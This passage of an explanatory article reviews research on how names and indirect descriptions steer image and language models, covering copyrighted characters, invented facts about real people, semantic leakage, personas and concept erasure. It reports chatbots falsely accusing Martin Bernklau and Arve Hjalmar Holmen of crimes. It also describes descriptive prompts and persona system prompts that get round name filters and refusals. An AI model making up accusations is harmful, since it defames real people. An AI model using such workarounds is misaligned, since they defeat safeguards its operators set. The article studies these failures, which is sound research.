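| A 60-word description | 21.0 |
| Five keywords ranked by LAION captions | 19.7 |
| 10 curated keywords | 14.0 |
| 20 curated keywords | 28.0 |
| 50 curated keywords | 29.7 |

Even the correct name produced only about 60 percent of the characters. Descriptions produced about 48 percent, or 24 characters, according to the paper's main text, but 21 according to its table. With either figure, five well-chosen keywords produced almost as many characters as a paragraph of description, and about two thirds as many as the name.

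The choice of words mattered as well as their number, since five keywords from LAION produced more characters than ten curated ones. Keywords chosen using counts from LAION captions usually worked better than those chosen using counts from ordinary text, which He and colleagues attribute to the wide use of LAION for training image models. When they ranked 100 descriptions of each character by closeness to the character's name in the text encoder, the top descriptions produced about 25 characters and the bottom ones 16.

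The automatic judge's errors limit how finely these numbers can be compared. At 82.5 percent agreement, it would misjudge about nine of every 50 pictures. The difference between 21.0 and 19.7 is far too small to mean anything, but the drop from 30 to 8 after a single wrong letter is too large for those errors to explain.

The other open image models produced between 25 and 34 of the characters when prompted with their names. The video model VideoFusion produced 28 and also generated characters from keywords alone. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 refused prompts containing a character's name but still drew some characters from 60-word descriptions. He and colleagues show examples of this but don't report how often it worked.

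### Why a typo fails and a description works

A model can generate Mario from "videogame, plumber" but usually not from his name with one wrong letter, even though a human reader would recognize him more easily from the misspelled name.

A text encoder processes tokens and doesn't compare spellings as a reader does, so changing one letter in a character's name can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar fragments. The model learned to associate the character with the original tokens, and little in its training linked the new ones to that character. "Videogame" and "plumber", by contrast, are intact words that appeared in many training captions.

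The misspelling also removes the only useful information in a one-word prompt, whereas misspelling one of five keywords would leave four intact. That would be a fairer comparison, but He and colleagues don't report it. They did find that adding irrelevant words such as "dancing" to a correctly spelled name generally made no difference, so the name also works in a longer prompt.

The contrast suggests that the model associates a character with many cues. The name is a strong one, but the others can still lead the model to produce the character when the name is missing.

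Some spelling changes leave the link intact. Stable Diffusion's encoder encoded "Thandie" and "Thandiwe" Newton nearly identically, but people use both spellings of her name, whereas He and colleagues replaced letters at random. Some of their replacements may also have produced a different real name with its own associations (changing one letter turns "Mario" into "Maria").

A company that wants to block a character can filter prompts for the character's name. The filter catches the most effective prompt and doesn't need to catch every typo, because most typos fail to produce the character anyway. But it doesn't block the ordinary words that also lead to the character.

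### When an ordinary word is also a name

Some words produce a character because they are also the character's name. Kaskov and colleagues also examined what they call proper-name bias in the study of ambiguous words described earlier. They gave image models single words such as "stitch", and people labeled the meanings that appeared in the pictures. The percentages below combine all 11 models.

| Prompt | Proper-name meaning | Share of pictures | Most common other meaning | Share of pictures |
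|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack | Person or animal named Jack | 95.6% | None appeared | 0% |
| bill | Person named Bill | 69.1% | Banknote | 23.3% |
| stitch | The cartoon character Stitch | 63.6% | Sewing stitch | 18.0% |
| mark | Person or animal named Mark | 58.7% | Trademark | 10.7% |
| bat | Batman | 38.5% | The animal | 87.3% |
| bug | Volkswagen Beetle | 10.9% | Insect | 90.2% |
| jelly | Person named Jelly | 0.2% | Gelatin dessert | 93.8% |

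Someone who wanted a picture of needlework and typed "stitch" was more than three times as likely to get Disney's blue alien instead. Capitalization can't separate the two meanings in models that use CLIP's original text encoder, which treats uppercase and lowercase letters the same.

The two percentages for "bat" add up to 125.8, so at least a quarter of the pictures must have shown Batman alongside the animal instead of replacing it. His case also differs from Stitch's because the prompt contains only part of his name. Perhaps captions of Batman pictures often use "bat" as a separate word, for his symbol or his equipment, but Kaskov and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

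They describe the bias toward proper names as pronounced, but this is true of only some of the seven words. "Bug" and "jelly" nearly always produced the ordinary meaning. The figures for "jack", "bill" and "mark" are hard to interpret, because nothing in a picture of a man shows that his name is Jack. Those results show that the models often treat the word as a first name, but not that they depict a particular Jack. "Stitch" and "bat" are better evidence, since people can recognize the characters.

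The paper presents these words as examples, so they can't show how common the problem is across the language. The prompts were also as short as possible, and a longer one such as "A stitch in blue thread on white linen" gives a model much more context. Kaskov and colleagues found that expanding one-word prompts reduced the related problem of double meanings.

### Did the user ask for the character?

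One objection to research on indirect anchors is that the prompts describe the characters so closely that the results are unsurprising. On this view, a user who asks for a mustachioed plumber in a red cap and blue overalls, surrounded by pipes and coins, is asking for Mario.

For the 60-word descriptions, the objection is largely right. He and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each character's appearance without using the name, so the descriptions were meant to identify the characters. In a separate test, they used a language model to check whether 200 such descriptions resembled any copyrighted character. It flagged 94 percent of them, compared with 3 percent of 200 ordinary prompts. If a language model can tell from the text alone that a description is of a famous character, an image of that character isn't an unintended association. The image shows that a system can draw the character without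 the name, which matters for filters but is little evidence about characters that appear by accident.

The same applies to descriptions of real people. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, wrote prompts that described about 300 celebrities and more than 200 symbols, such as landmarks and logos, without naming them. They tested six systems, including Stable Diffusion XL, Midjourney and DALL-E 3, and used face-recognition software to check the celebrities. More famous people appeared more readily, which would be expected if the training data included more pictures of them. But a prompt can leave out a name and still make its subject obvious. The one for Michael Jackson mentions the "King of Pop", the Moonwalk and *Thriller*, and the one for the Eiffel Tower describes an iron lattice tower in France that symbolizes Paris.

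The five keywords that GPT-4 suggested either described a character's appearance or were closely related to the character, and the second group can include titles, brands and other characters. A later study that followed the same method used keyword prompts containing "Star Wars", "Sega", "batmobile" and "Peter Pan". A prompt with "Sega" and "rings" points to Sonic the Hedgehog almost as directly as his name does. The 19.7 characters that He and colleagues obtained from five keywords therefore do not show how often generic words produce a character.

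The objection is weakest for two-word prompts. A woman in green overalls with a wrench, drawn in chunky pixels, would fully satisfy the prompt "videogame, plumber". Mario's mustache, his red cap and the letter on it are details that are not in the prompt.

According to The Decoder's *DALL-E 3 can generate copyrighted motifs without explicit prompt*, the illustrator Reid Southen and the researcher Gary Marcus used DALL-E 3 through Microsoft Designer and got SpongeBob SquarePants from "animated sponge" and Mario from "video game Italian". The same prompts produced harmless pictures in ChatGPT, which had additional safeguards, so the result depended on the whole service and not just the image model. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen also published recognizable film, television and game characters generated by Midjourney.

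ChatGPT's safeguards could fail too. One user asked it for concept art of a video-game plumber exploring mysterious pipes full of treasure. The first picture had little in common with Mario apart from a red cap. Without saying who the plumber was, the user then asked for the character to look into the camera, and ChatGPT produced an unmistakable Mario.

A user who types only "videogame, plumber" may still want Mario. Many people will think of him immediately when they read those words, and someone whose prompt was blocked for using his name might type them to get around the filter. We can't tell the user's motive from the prompt alone, but we can check whether a picture of somebody else would satisfy the prompt, and in this case it clearly would.

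There is also much less evidence for short prompts than for long ones. He et al. report that "videogame, plumber" works consistently, but they give no success rate for two-word prompts across the 50 characters. The DALL-E 3 examples come from people who were looking for failures and don't say how many other prompts they tried.

Using any of these studies to estimate how often accidents happen raises another problem. He and colleagues started with a famous character and searched for words that would produce it, whereas an ordinary user starts with words and may have no character in mind. A model could produce Mario every time someone types "videogame, plumber" and still almost never produce an unrequested character in everyday use, because few people type those words. Estimating the everyday rate would require a large sample of prompts from people who wanted something new, with judges looking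 for any recognizable character in the results.

### Measuring what the prompt doesn't explain

A paper in the Creative AI track of the NeurIPS 2025 conference proposes a way to separate the model's contribution from the user's. Wang and Haverals, in *Prompt-Character Divergence*, use a CLIP-type model to compare a picture x with the prompt p and with the name of a character c:

divergence = cos(picture x, name c) − cos(picture x, prompt p)

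A higher divergence score means the picture is closer to the character's name relative to the prompt. If a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to "Mario" and 0.25 to the prompt, its score is 0.05. Most scores in the study were negative because a prompt usually describes its picture better than a bare name does.

They also measured name proximity, the similarity between the prompt and the character's name, to estimate how explicitly the prompt asks for the character. They tested ten characters with 20 prompts each on Playground v2.5, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, and three people judged whether each of the 600 pictures resembled its character. They then split each model's pictures into four groups, using the median of each measure. The table shows the share of pictures in each group that resembled the character.

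| Name proximity | Divergence | Playground v2.5 | Stable Diffusion XL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 62.9% | 54.1% | 76.7% |
| High | High | 78.5% | 66.7% | 77.2% |
| Low | Low | 18.0% | 15.6% | 19.0% |
| High | Low | 10.3% | 13.9% | 21.4% |

Wang and Haverals attribute the resemblance in the first row mainly to the model, because the prompts were vague and the pictures still showed the character. But the rows with high divergence contain more resemblance partly because of how divergence is calculated. The first term of the formula rises when a picture looks like the character, so sorting pictures by divergence groups many of the lookalikes together.

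With the groups combined, name proximity in the prompt made a fairly small difference in DeepFloyd. The character appeared in 44 of the 101 pictures (44 percent) from prompts with low name proximity and in 53 of the 99 (54 percent) from prompts with high name proximity.

Many of the prompts with low name proximity were not vague. One describes a mustachioed plumber with an emblem on his red cap, blue overalls and a matching red shirt, in a game world with pipes, coins and brick blocks, yet it scored only 0.057 for proximity to "Mario". A list of loosely related words beginning with "Genesis, zone, Sega, cool, fast" scored 0.673 for Sonic. Name proximity therefore seems to reflect whether a prompt is a sentence or a list of keywords more than whether it identifies the character. Wang and Haverals acknowledge that detailed descriptions can score too low, but this undermines their interpretation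 of the first row, since some of the supposedly vague prompts could hardly describe anyone else.

The divergence score has a related problem. If the whole prompt is "Mario", the prompt and the name are identical, so the two terms cancel and the score is exactly zero. The average scores for the three models were between −0.106 and −0.079, so zero counts as high. The method would place the resulting picture in Wang and Haverals's "mixed attribution" group, even though the user asked only for Mario.

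The measure partly tracks human judgments of resemblance, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.65 depending on the model, although GPT-4.1-mini did better when asked directly whether a picture resembled the character. Wang and Haverals reply that their measure is supposed to give a different answer when the user wanted the resemblance. That is a fair aim, but testing whether the measure achieves it would require knowing what users wanted, and no user wrote any of the prompts. A language model wrote some, and the researchers assembled the others from keywords that often occur with the characters' names in LAION captions.

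Human judges saw a resemblance in 76.7 percent of the pictures for superheroes such as Batman and Spider-Man, but in only 20 to 22 percent for Pikachu and Tinker Bell. Wang and Haverals say the number of training pictures doesn't explain the gap. However, the prompts differed from character to character, so some may have made their character easier to recognize.

### What may differ in newer models

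These experiments used models released between 2022 and 2025, and their rates may not apply to current systems. The move from alt-text to long machine-written captions could make models produce famous characters from prompts that don't name them either more or less often. A hundred-word caption that names Mario and describes his clothes, his surroundings and the picture's style links many more ordinary words to him than a short caption does. But long captions also describe thousands of unknown characters in similar detail, which gives a model more examples of plumbers and cartoon sponges who aren't famous.

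Prompt rewriting makes the outcome harder to predict. Given "videogame, plumber", a language model might invent a character with a green jacket and a robotic arm, or it might add a mustache and a red cap because it has learned the same associations from text. In the second case, the generator would receive a detailed description of Mario that the user never wrote. A test on a current system should therefore record the rewritten prompt as well as the picture, so that readers can tell which of the two models introduced the character.

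### The studios' case against Midjourney

Film studios have made unrequested characters part of a copyright dispute. In June 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a federal court in California. The prompts described in the opening pages of their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) name the characters, such as Darth Vader or the Minions in a particular setting. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes another such prompt, "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". If the allegations are accurate, these pictures show that Midjourney could draw the characters, but they aren't unintended associations, because the prompts named the characters.

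A separate complaint from September 2025, Warner Bros. Discovery's *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), alleges that the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle" produced Superman, Batman and the Flash without naming them. The word "classic" may suggest established heroes, but the prompt doesn't describe anyone's costume, and two invented heroes in an old-fashioned drawing style would have satisfied it. The prompt is closer to "videogame, plumber" than to a 60-word description. The complaint doesn't indicate how often the prompt had this result, and like the rest of both complaints, this is one side's allegation and not a court's finding.

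Disney and Universal say that Midjourney could reject prompts that request their characters and screen the finished pictures. A filter for names would stop "Darth Vader" but not "classic comic book superhero battle", whereas a check on the picture could catch both. Warner Bros. Discovery alleges that Midjourney has already shown it can do something similar. When Midjourney launched its video feature, it reportedly refused to animate many pictures of the studio's characters, but it later removed the restriction.

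Warner Bros. Discovery also suggests leaving its works, such as films and comics, out of the training data. That would weaken the associations, but fan drawings and photographs of costumes and toys would remain. These also show Superman's red cape and the letter on his chest, often with captions about superheroes.

Leaving a character's name out of a prompt may not protect users from liability either. He et al. note that courts in many legal systems consider whether a picture is substantially similar to the protected character, and warn that users could be liable for a character they produced by accident. They also cite a Chinese court that held an image-generation service liable for pictures of the superhero Ultraman.

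## What names do in language models

An unintended association in an image model produces something visible, such as a face, a costume or a pipe on a table. In a language model, it can produce a false statement about a real person, which is often harder to notice because a sentence about an invented crime looks like any other. A name can also influence the rest of a story, or lead the model to adopt a whole personality when a user tells it to speak as someone.

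### How a model tells familiar names from unfamiliar ones

A language model represents each token as a vector, which successive layers revise. Researchers often study these vectors by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each one as the sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. A feature is usually easier to interpret than a neuron, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In Claude 3.0 Sonnet, Anthropic found features for particular people and cities, such as Rosalind Franklin and San Francisco. These features responded to names and descriptions in many languages and to images, much like the CLIP neurons for Donald Trump and Spider-Man.

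Other features respond to familiar names in general. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for them in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and later in Meta's Llama 3.1. They first asked Gemma for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded everything in between. For each feature, they then calculated

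separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

and reversed the subtraction to find features for unfamiliar names. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four categories, so a feature that worked only for films could not rank high. The best ones appeared in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

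To test whether these features affect the model's answers, the researchers added a feature's pattern d to the vectors at the end of the name and the end of the question:

new vector = old vector + α · d

They chose α so that the added part was about twice as long as the original vector, a drastic change. With the unfamiliar-name feature added, the smaller Gemma 2 chat model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the familiar-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, though, it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, when the unmodified model had declined to answer. The larger Gemma model and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

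The unfamiliar-name feature also seems to block recall. Certain parts of Gemma's later layers copy facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. These parts attend more to familiar names than to unfamiliar ones, and adding the unfamiliar-name feature reduced that attention even when the name was famous.

Asking a model whether it knows a name is a poor way to find out. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" even for entities it had got every fact wrong about.

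### When a familiar name leads to an invented fact

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". This is a sensible guess about an unknown person, because such sentences in the training data nearly always continue with a sport. When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

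The researchers traced the difference to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. A name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group so that the model can reply. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

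The arrangement fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. It responded that it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The Karpathy prompt activated several of the features for known names and answers, though more weakly than the Jordan prompt did. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer.

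As a simplified example, suppose the "can't answer" signal starts at 1 and the model refuses whenever it stays above 0.5. "Michael Jordan" lowers it by 0.9, "Andrej Karpathy" by 0.6 and "Josh Batson" by nothing. The model then answers the questions about Jordan and Karpathy, but it has learned the requested fact only for Jordan, so for Karpathy it makes up something typical of his field. Recognizing Karpathy's name led Haiku to invent a paper, whereas image models invent a face for "Jolie Fuster" because they don't recognize the name.

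The evidence for this mechanism is good but incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps in a substitute network that only approximates Haiku, although they confirmed the main effects in Haiku itself. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. They also had to change the features far more than they normally vary. Activating the unfamiliar-name features alone did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan, but a similar change made Gemma refuse a question about a famous player. Familiarity therefore appears to affect refusals in several models, but the details may differ.

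A signal about the answer would give a better warning than one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier Gemma chat model whose activation tended to differ between questions the model later answered correctly and questions it got wrong. Given one question of each kind, the feature would distinguish them about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. It also responded to ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report of a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

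### The reporter and the crimes he covered

A model can learn to recognize a name without learning much about the person. This may have happened with Martin Bernklau, a veteran court reporter. In 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot reportedly accused him of serious crimes he had covered, including child abuse and fraud. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, Copilot also gave out his contact details, and the accusations reappeared after Microsoft tried to remove them.

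heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes what seems to be the same case, though it names ChatGPT as the chatbot, and explains that the system mixed up the journalist with the cases he wrote about. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* (2024) points more generally to the fact that language models generate text from statistical probabilities. Both explanations are plausible, but they are interpretations of what the chatbot wrote and don't come from an examination of the model.

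A reporter's name may appear above hundreds of articles about crimes. If an article withholds the defendant's name, as court reports often do, the reporter's may be the only full name on the page. A model trained on such pages would learn a strong link between the reporter's name and the crimes, but much less about the reporter's role in covering them. The name would also be familiar enough to keep the model from refusing to answer, as Karpathy's was in Haiku.

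However, Copilot can also search the web, so it may have confused the reporter with the defendants while summarizing articles it had just retrieved. In that case, the error didn't depend on anything it had learned about him in training. The return of the accusations doesn't show which explanation is correct, because a filter that missed some wordings would let them through in either case.

### The man who asked ChatGPT about himself

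The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen is harder to explain. Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It said the boys were found in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. In a complaint on Holmen's behalf, noyb (2025), a European privacy organization, says that no one has ever accused him of a crime. But Trondheim is his hometown, he has three sons, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the gap between two of his own.

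No one has established a specific cause in Holmen's case. The complaint offers only the general explanation that language models calculate which words are likely to appear together. Bernklau's case probably arose from confusion between a writer and his subject, but that explanation doesn't fit Holmen, who had no public connection to any crime.

The wording of the question may have contributed to ChatGPT's answer about Holmen. In ordinary text, "Who is …?" usually introduces someone with a public reputation, and the answer began by calling Holmen a person who "gained attention due to a tragic event". After that opening, a description of a tragedy was the likely continuation, and private people often appear in the news because of crimes or accidents. This would explain why the answer took the form of a crime story, but not why ChatGPT answered at all. A common first name and surname don't seem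 to be enough to make a full name look familiar, at least in Gemma, where "Wilson Brown" still activated the unfamiliar-name feature.

The correct details don't prove that the model had information about Holmen. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so it is a reasonable guess for someone with a Norwegian name. Suppose a model inventing a life for a Norwegian man would choose the right city one time in ten and the right number of sons one time in twenty. It would get both right once in 200 attempts. If it invented biographies for 10,000 such men, about 50 would find both details correct, and they would be the most likely to complain. The details could also have come from the training data or from information stored in Holmen's account, and the complaint doesn't rule out either.

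When Holmen contacted OpenAI, he received a standard reply. noyb then filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority under the GDPR, the European data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the news agency AFP, according to Dawn (2025).

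By the time of the complaint in March 2025, ChatGPT had begun to search the web when asked about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) warns that the false information may still be in the model. It is also possible that the model never stored a story about him. If it generated the story from general associations with Norwegian names and crime reports, there is no false record to delete, and the remedy would be to make the model refuse to answer. noyb reports that in an earlier case, about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI said it could block data for certain prompts but not correct it.

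### Details that color the rest of a text

Names can also affect parts of a text that aren't about the person named. Given "His name is Cedar. His friend lives in a", the chat version of Llama 2 70B continued with "treehouse". When the name was Ocean, the friend lived in a houseboat. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. The title refers to an example in which GPT-4o made a man who liked yellow a school bus driver.

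The researchers wrote 109 prompts that each contained an irrelevant detail, such as a name, a color or a favorite animal, and paired each with a control prompt without that detail. They then checked which of the two answers was closer in meaning to the detail. The leak rate is the share of pairs in which the answer to the prompt with the detail was closer, with ties counting as half. A model that ignored the details would score 50 percent.

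The study covered 13 models, with ten answers per prompt at each of four randomness settings. All 13 models scored above 50 percent on each of three automatic measures of similarity. The table shows the leak rates for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.3 | 68.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 70.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 70.4 | 85.0 |
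| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 68.1 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76.3 | 71.2 | 77.3 |

These rates sound higher than they are because chance alone gives 50 percent. Suppose the detail pulls a share q of the answers toward it, and the remaining pairs split evenly. Then

leak rate = q + (1 − q) / 2, so q = 2 × leak rate − 1

For GPT-4o, this means the detail affected 41 to 70 percent of the answers, depending on the measure. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also compared answers from Llama 3 70B Instruct. Their judgments gave a leak rate of 66.7 percent, which means the detail affected about a third of the answers. The automatic measures may therefore overstate the effect, although the two judges also noticed it.

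Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than the base models. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and "a treehouse" seems more specific than "a small town". The Llama models also leaked most when they always picked the most probable token, so random choices during generation don't explain the leakage.

The researchers also asked GPT-4o for short stories about children with 23 different names. A child named Coral lived in a seaside town, collected shells and met crabs and dolphins. Even after the researchers deleted the names from the stories, leak rates were between 60.9 and 78.7 percent.

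It is debatable whether all of these associations are unintended. A human author might also set a story about Coral by the sea, and a person completing the sentence about Cedar's friend might assume that the name was there for a reason. Gonen and colleagues accept that people may disagree about how surprising the effect is, and that it can be good or bad depending on the use. But a novelist who chose "Coral" for its sound has no obvious way to tell the model that, so the story may still include seashells.

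The researchers wrote the prompts to elicit leakage, so the rates don't show how often it happens in everyday use. Names such as Coral, Cedar and Melody are also ordinary words, which makes leakage easy to detect. The results are weaker evidence about names like Katie, whose associations come mainly from the people who have them.

### Famous names in logic problems

A famous person's name leads a model to use knowledge about that person even when the question doesn't call for it. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A Peek into Token Bias* with problems like this one: Taylor Swift will go on tour in 2027. Is it more likely that her first show is a flop, or that it is a flop but she eventually sells over a million tickets for the tour?

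The first option is always at least as likely, because every case that fits the second also fits the first:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People often choose the more detailed option when the added detail seems plausible, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. The researchers gave nine models 100 such problems about celebrities, then replaced each celebrity's name with an ordinary one, so that "Taylor Swift" became "Lauren". They counted the problems each model gained (wrong with the celebrity, right without) and lost (the reverse), and calculated

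z = (gained − lost) / √(gained + lost)

If the name made no difference, gains and losses should be about equal and z should be close to zero. With a plain question, GPT-4o gained 19 problems and lost 3, which gives a z of 3.4. Claude 3 Sonnet gained 33 and lost 4.

The researchers write that they found a statistically significant effect in every case, but their full results show one in only 19 of the 54 combinations of nine models and six kinds of prompt. Thirteen of those 19 were among the 18 combinations in which the prompt contained no solved example. With one or three examples in the prompt, the effect was significant in only 6 of 36. When GPT-4o saw three examples and answered directly, changing the names made no difference on any of the 100 problems. The tests may have missed some smaller effects, since 100 problems is a small sample.

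Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on superficial patterns instead of reasoning. The celebrity test is weak evidence for this broad claim, because changing the name also changes how tempting the wrong answer is. Selling a million tickets is almost certain for Taylor Swift and doubtful for an unknown Lauren. The logic is the same in both versions, but the Lauren version is easier, and people might do better on it too. The test does show that a model's associations with a name can interfere with its answer to a question that requires only logic.

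Another experiment changed a name that had no bearing on the question. The best-known example of the conjunction fallacy concerns Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. People tend to think it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. The researchers included this problem and its solution in the prompt as an example, then gave the models 500 other problems. When they rewrote the example to be about someone called Bob, performance fell significantly in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt. The largest drop among the Llama models was a net 47 percentage points, for Llama 3 70B Instruct, which failed 253 problems it had solved with the Linda example and solved 18 it had failed.

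The models had probably seen the Linda problem many times in training, along with discussions of the fallacy, so her name may have prompted them to avoid it. The paper describes the change both as swapping names and as rephrasing the example, so other wording changes may also have contributed.

The names of institutions also had an effect. The researchers used 200 invalid arguments of the form "roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, therefore some roses fade quickly". They attributed the claims first to reputable sources such as Bloomberg and MIT, then to disreputable ones such as the "Daily Rumor" and an anonymous blog. With the disreputable sources, the models rejected the arguments significantly more often in 25 of 54 combinations and significantly less often in none. But all the arguments were invalid, so a model could also score better by simply rejecting more arguments, valid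 or not. Adding valid arguments would show whether the models had reasoned more carefully.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that language models are "not yet genuine reasoners" applies to that generation. The pairs of problems would work equally well for testing current models, if the sample is large enough to detect an effect in models that rarely make mistakes.

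### Speaking as a named person

Users can also put a name in a prompt to set the tone of everything the model writes. Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, measured this effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in March 2023. They used the system prompt, a standing instruction for the whole conversation, to tell the model to speak exactly like a given persona. The 90 personas were 69 public figures, 12 people with common names and nine generic characters such as "a good person".

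In the main test, researchers asked each persona to say something bad about a country, a religion, a profession or another subject. They generated five answers for each combination, scored them from 0 to 1 with an automatic toxicity detector, and recorded the highest score. They also estimated how often the model answered a hostile request instead of refusing it.

| Persona | Average toxicity | Requests answered |
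|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 55% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |

Individual names mattered too. Among male politicians, the average was 0.13 for Nelson Mandela and 0.35 for Richard Nixon. The researchers asked an older OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "good" or "bad", and the probability of "bad" correlated with the persona's toxicity at 0.7. This suggests that a name brings a reputation with it, including judgments the user never put into the prompt.

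But the effect doesn't require a name, since the persona "a bad person" led to more toxic answers than the dictators did. The paper's headline finding, an increase in toxicity of up to six times, comes from generic personas like this one. The size of the effect also depends on the request. Averaged over the personas, toxicity was 0.28 when the researchers asked for something bad about a subject, but 0.17 when they simply asked for something about it. When the personas completed unfinished sentences from an existing test set, dictators scored 0.16, compared with 0.09 for no persona. The names therefore had their largest effect when the user asked for something hostile, partly because they made the model less likely to refuse.

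The roles also led ChatGPT to invent opinions. Speaking as Steve Jobs, it dismissed the European Union as a relic of the past. Someone who sees this sentence without the prompt may think Jobs said it. Deshpande and colleagues point out that such output could defame the person being imitated.

A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the role disappears when a conversation starts without the instruction. Further training does change the weights, and its effects can carry over to every later conversation. The persona experiment tested only prompts, and its scores come from a model from early 2023, not from today's chatbots.

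### A surname from the web

When asked its surname in July 2025, the chatbot Grok 4 answered "MechaHitler". Its developer, xAI, explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Grok has no surname, so it searched the web for one. The search found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself by that name, so the chatbot's own earlier output served as apparent evidence of what it was called.

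On this account, the association came from text that Grok had just retrieved, not from its weights. The statement describes a similar problem with the question "What do you think?" Grok's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. The name "xAI" thus determined whose views the model looked for.

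xAI responded by changing Grok's prompts and publishing the details. A change of prompt can stop a model from running a search or tell it to ignore certain results, so the remedy fits the explanation. It doesn't confirm it, because an instruction can also suppress an association that the model learned in training. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports the same statement, so it adds no independent evidence about the cause.

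Web search gave Grok a false name, but it stopped ChatGPT from calling Holmen a murderer. To find the source of such an error, a tester can ask the same question several times with search on and several times with it off. If the false claim appears only with search, the retrieved pages are the likely source. If it also appears without search, the model can produce it from its weights alone.

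## How methods for erasing a named concept work

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can refuse prompts containing "Mario" and check finished pictures for his face. The word filter misses prompts like "videogame, plumber", which can also produce Mario. Once the model is public, users can easily delete both safeguards from the code on their own computers.

Another option is to remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and retrain the model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out explicit images. The filtering only partly worked. From 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, version 1.4 generated 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 generated 417. Retraining a model every time a person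 or company asked for a removal would be too expensive.

Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept, which takes seconds to hours. Four methods from 2023 and 2024 introduced most of the ideas in use today and are now mainly baselines for newer methods. Most of the comparisons below, including those from 2026, use Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Steering away from a name

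Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), uses guidance in reverse. It trains the model to give a new noise estimate for the name:

target = ε(empty) − η × [ε(name) − ε(empty)]

Both estimates on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The bracket contains the difference between the estimate with the name and the estimate with an empty prompt. Ordinary guidance adds a multiple of this difference, whereas ESD subtracts a multiple of it. If the empty prompt gives 0.2 for one number in the grid and the name gives 0.5, then η = 1 makes the target 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. The method needs no photographs of the person, because the model generates its own half-finished pictures to train on.

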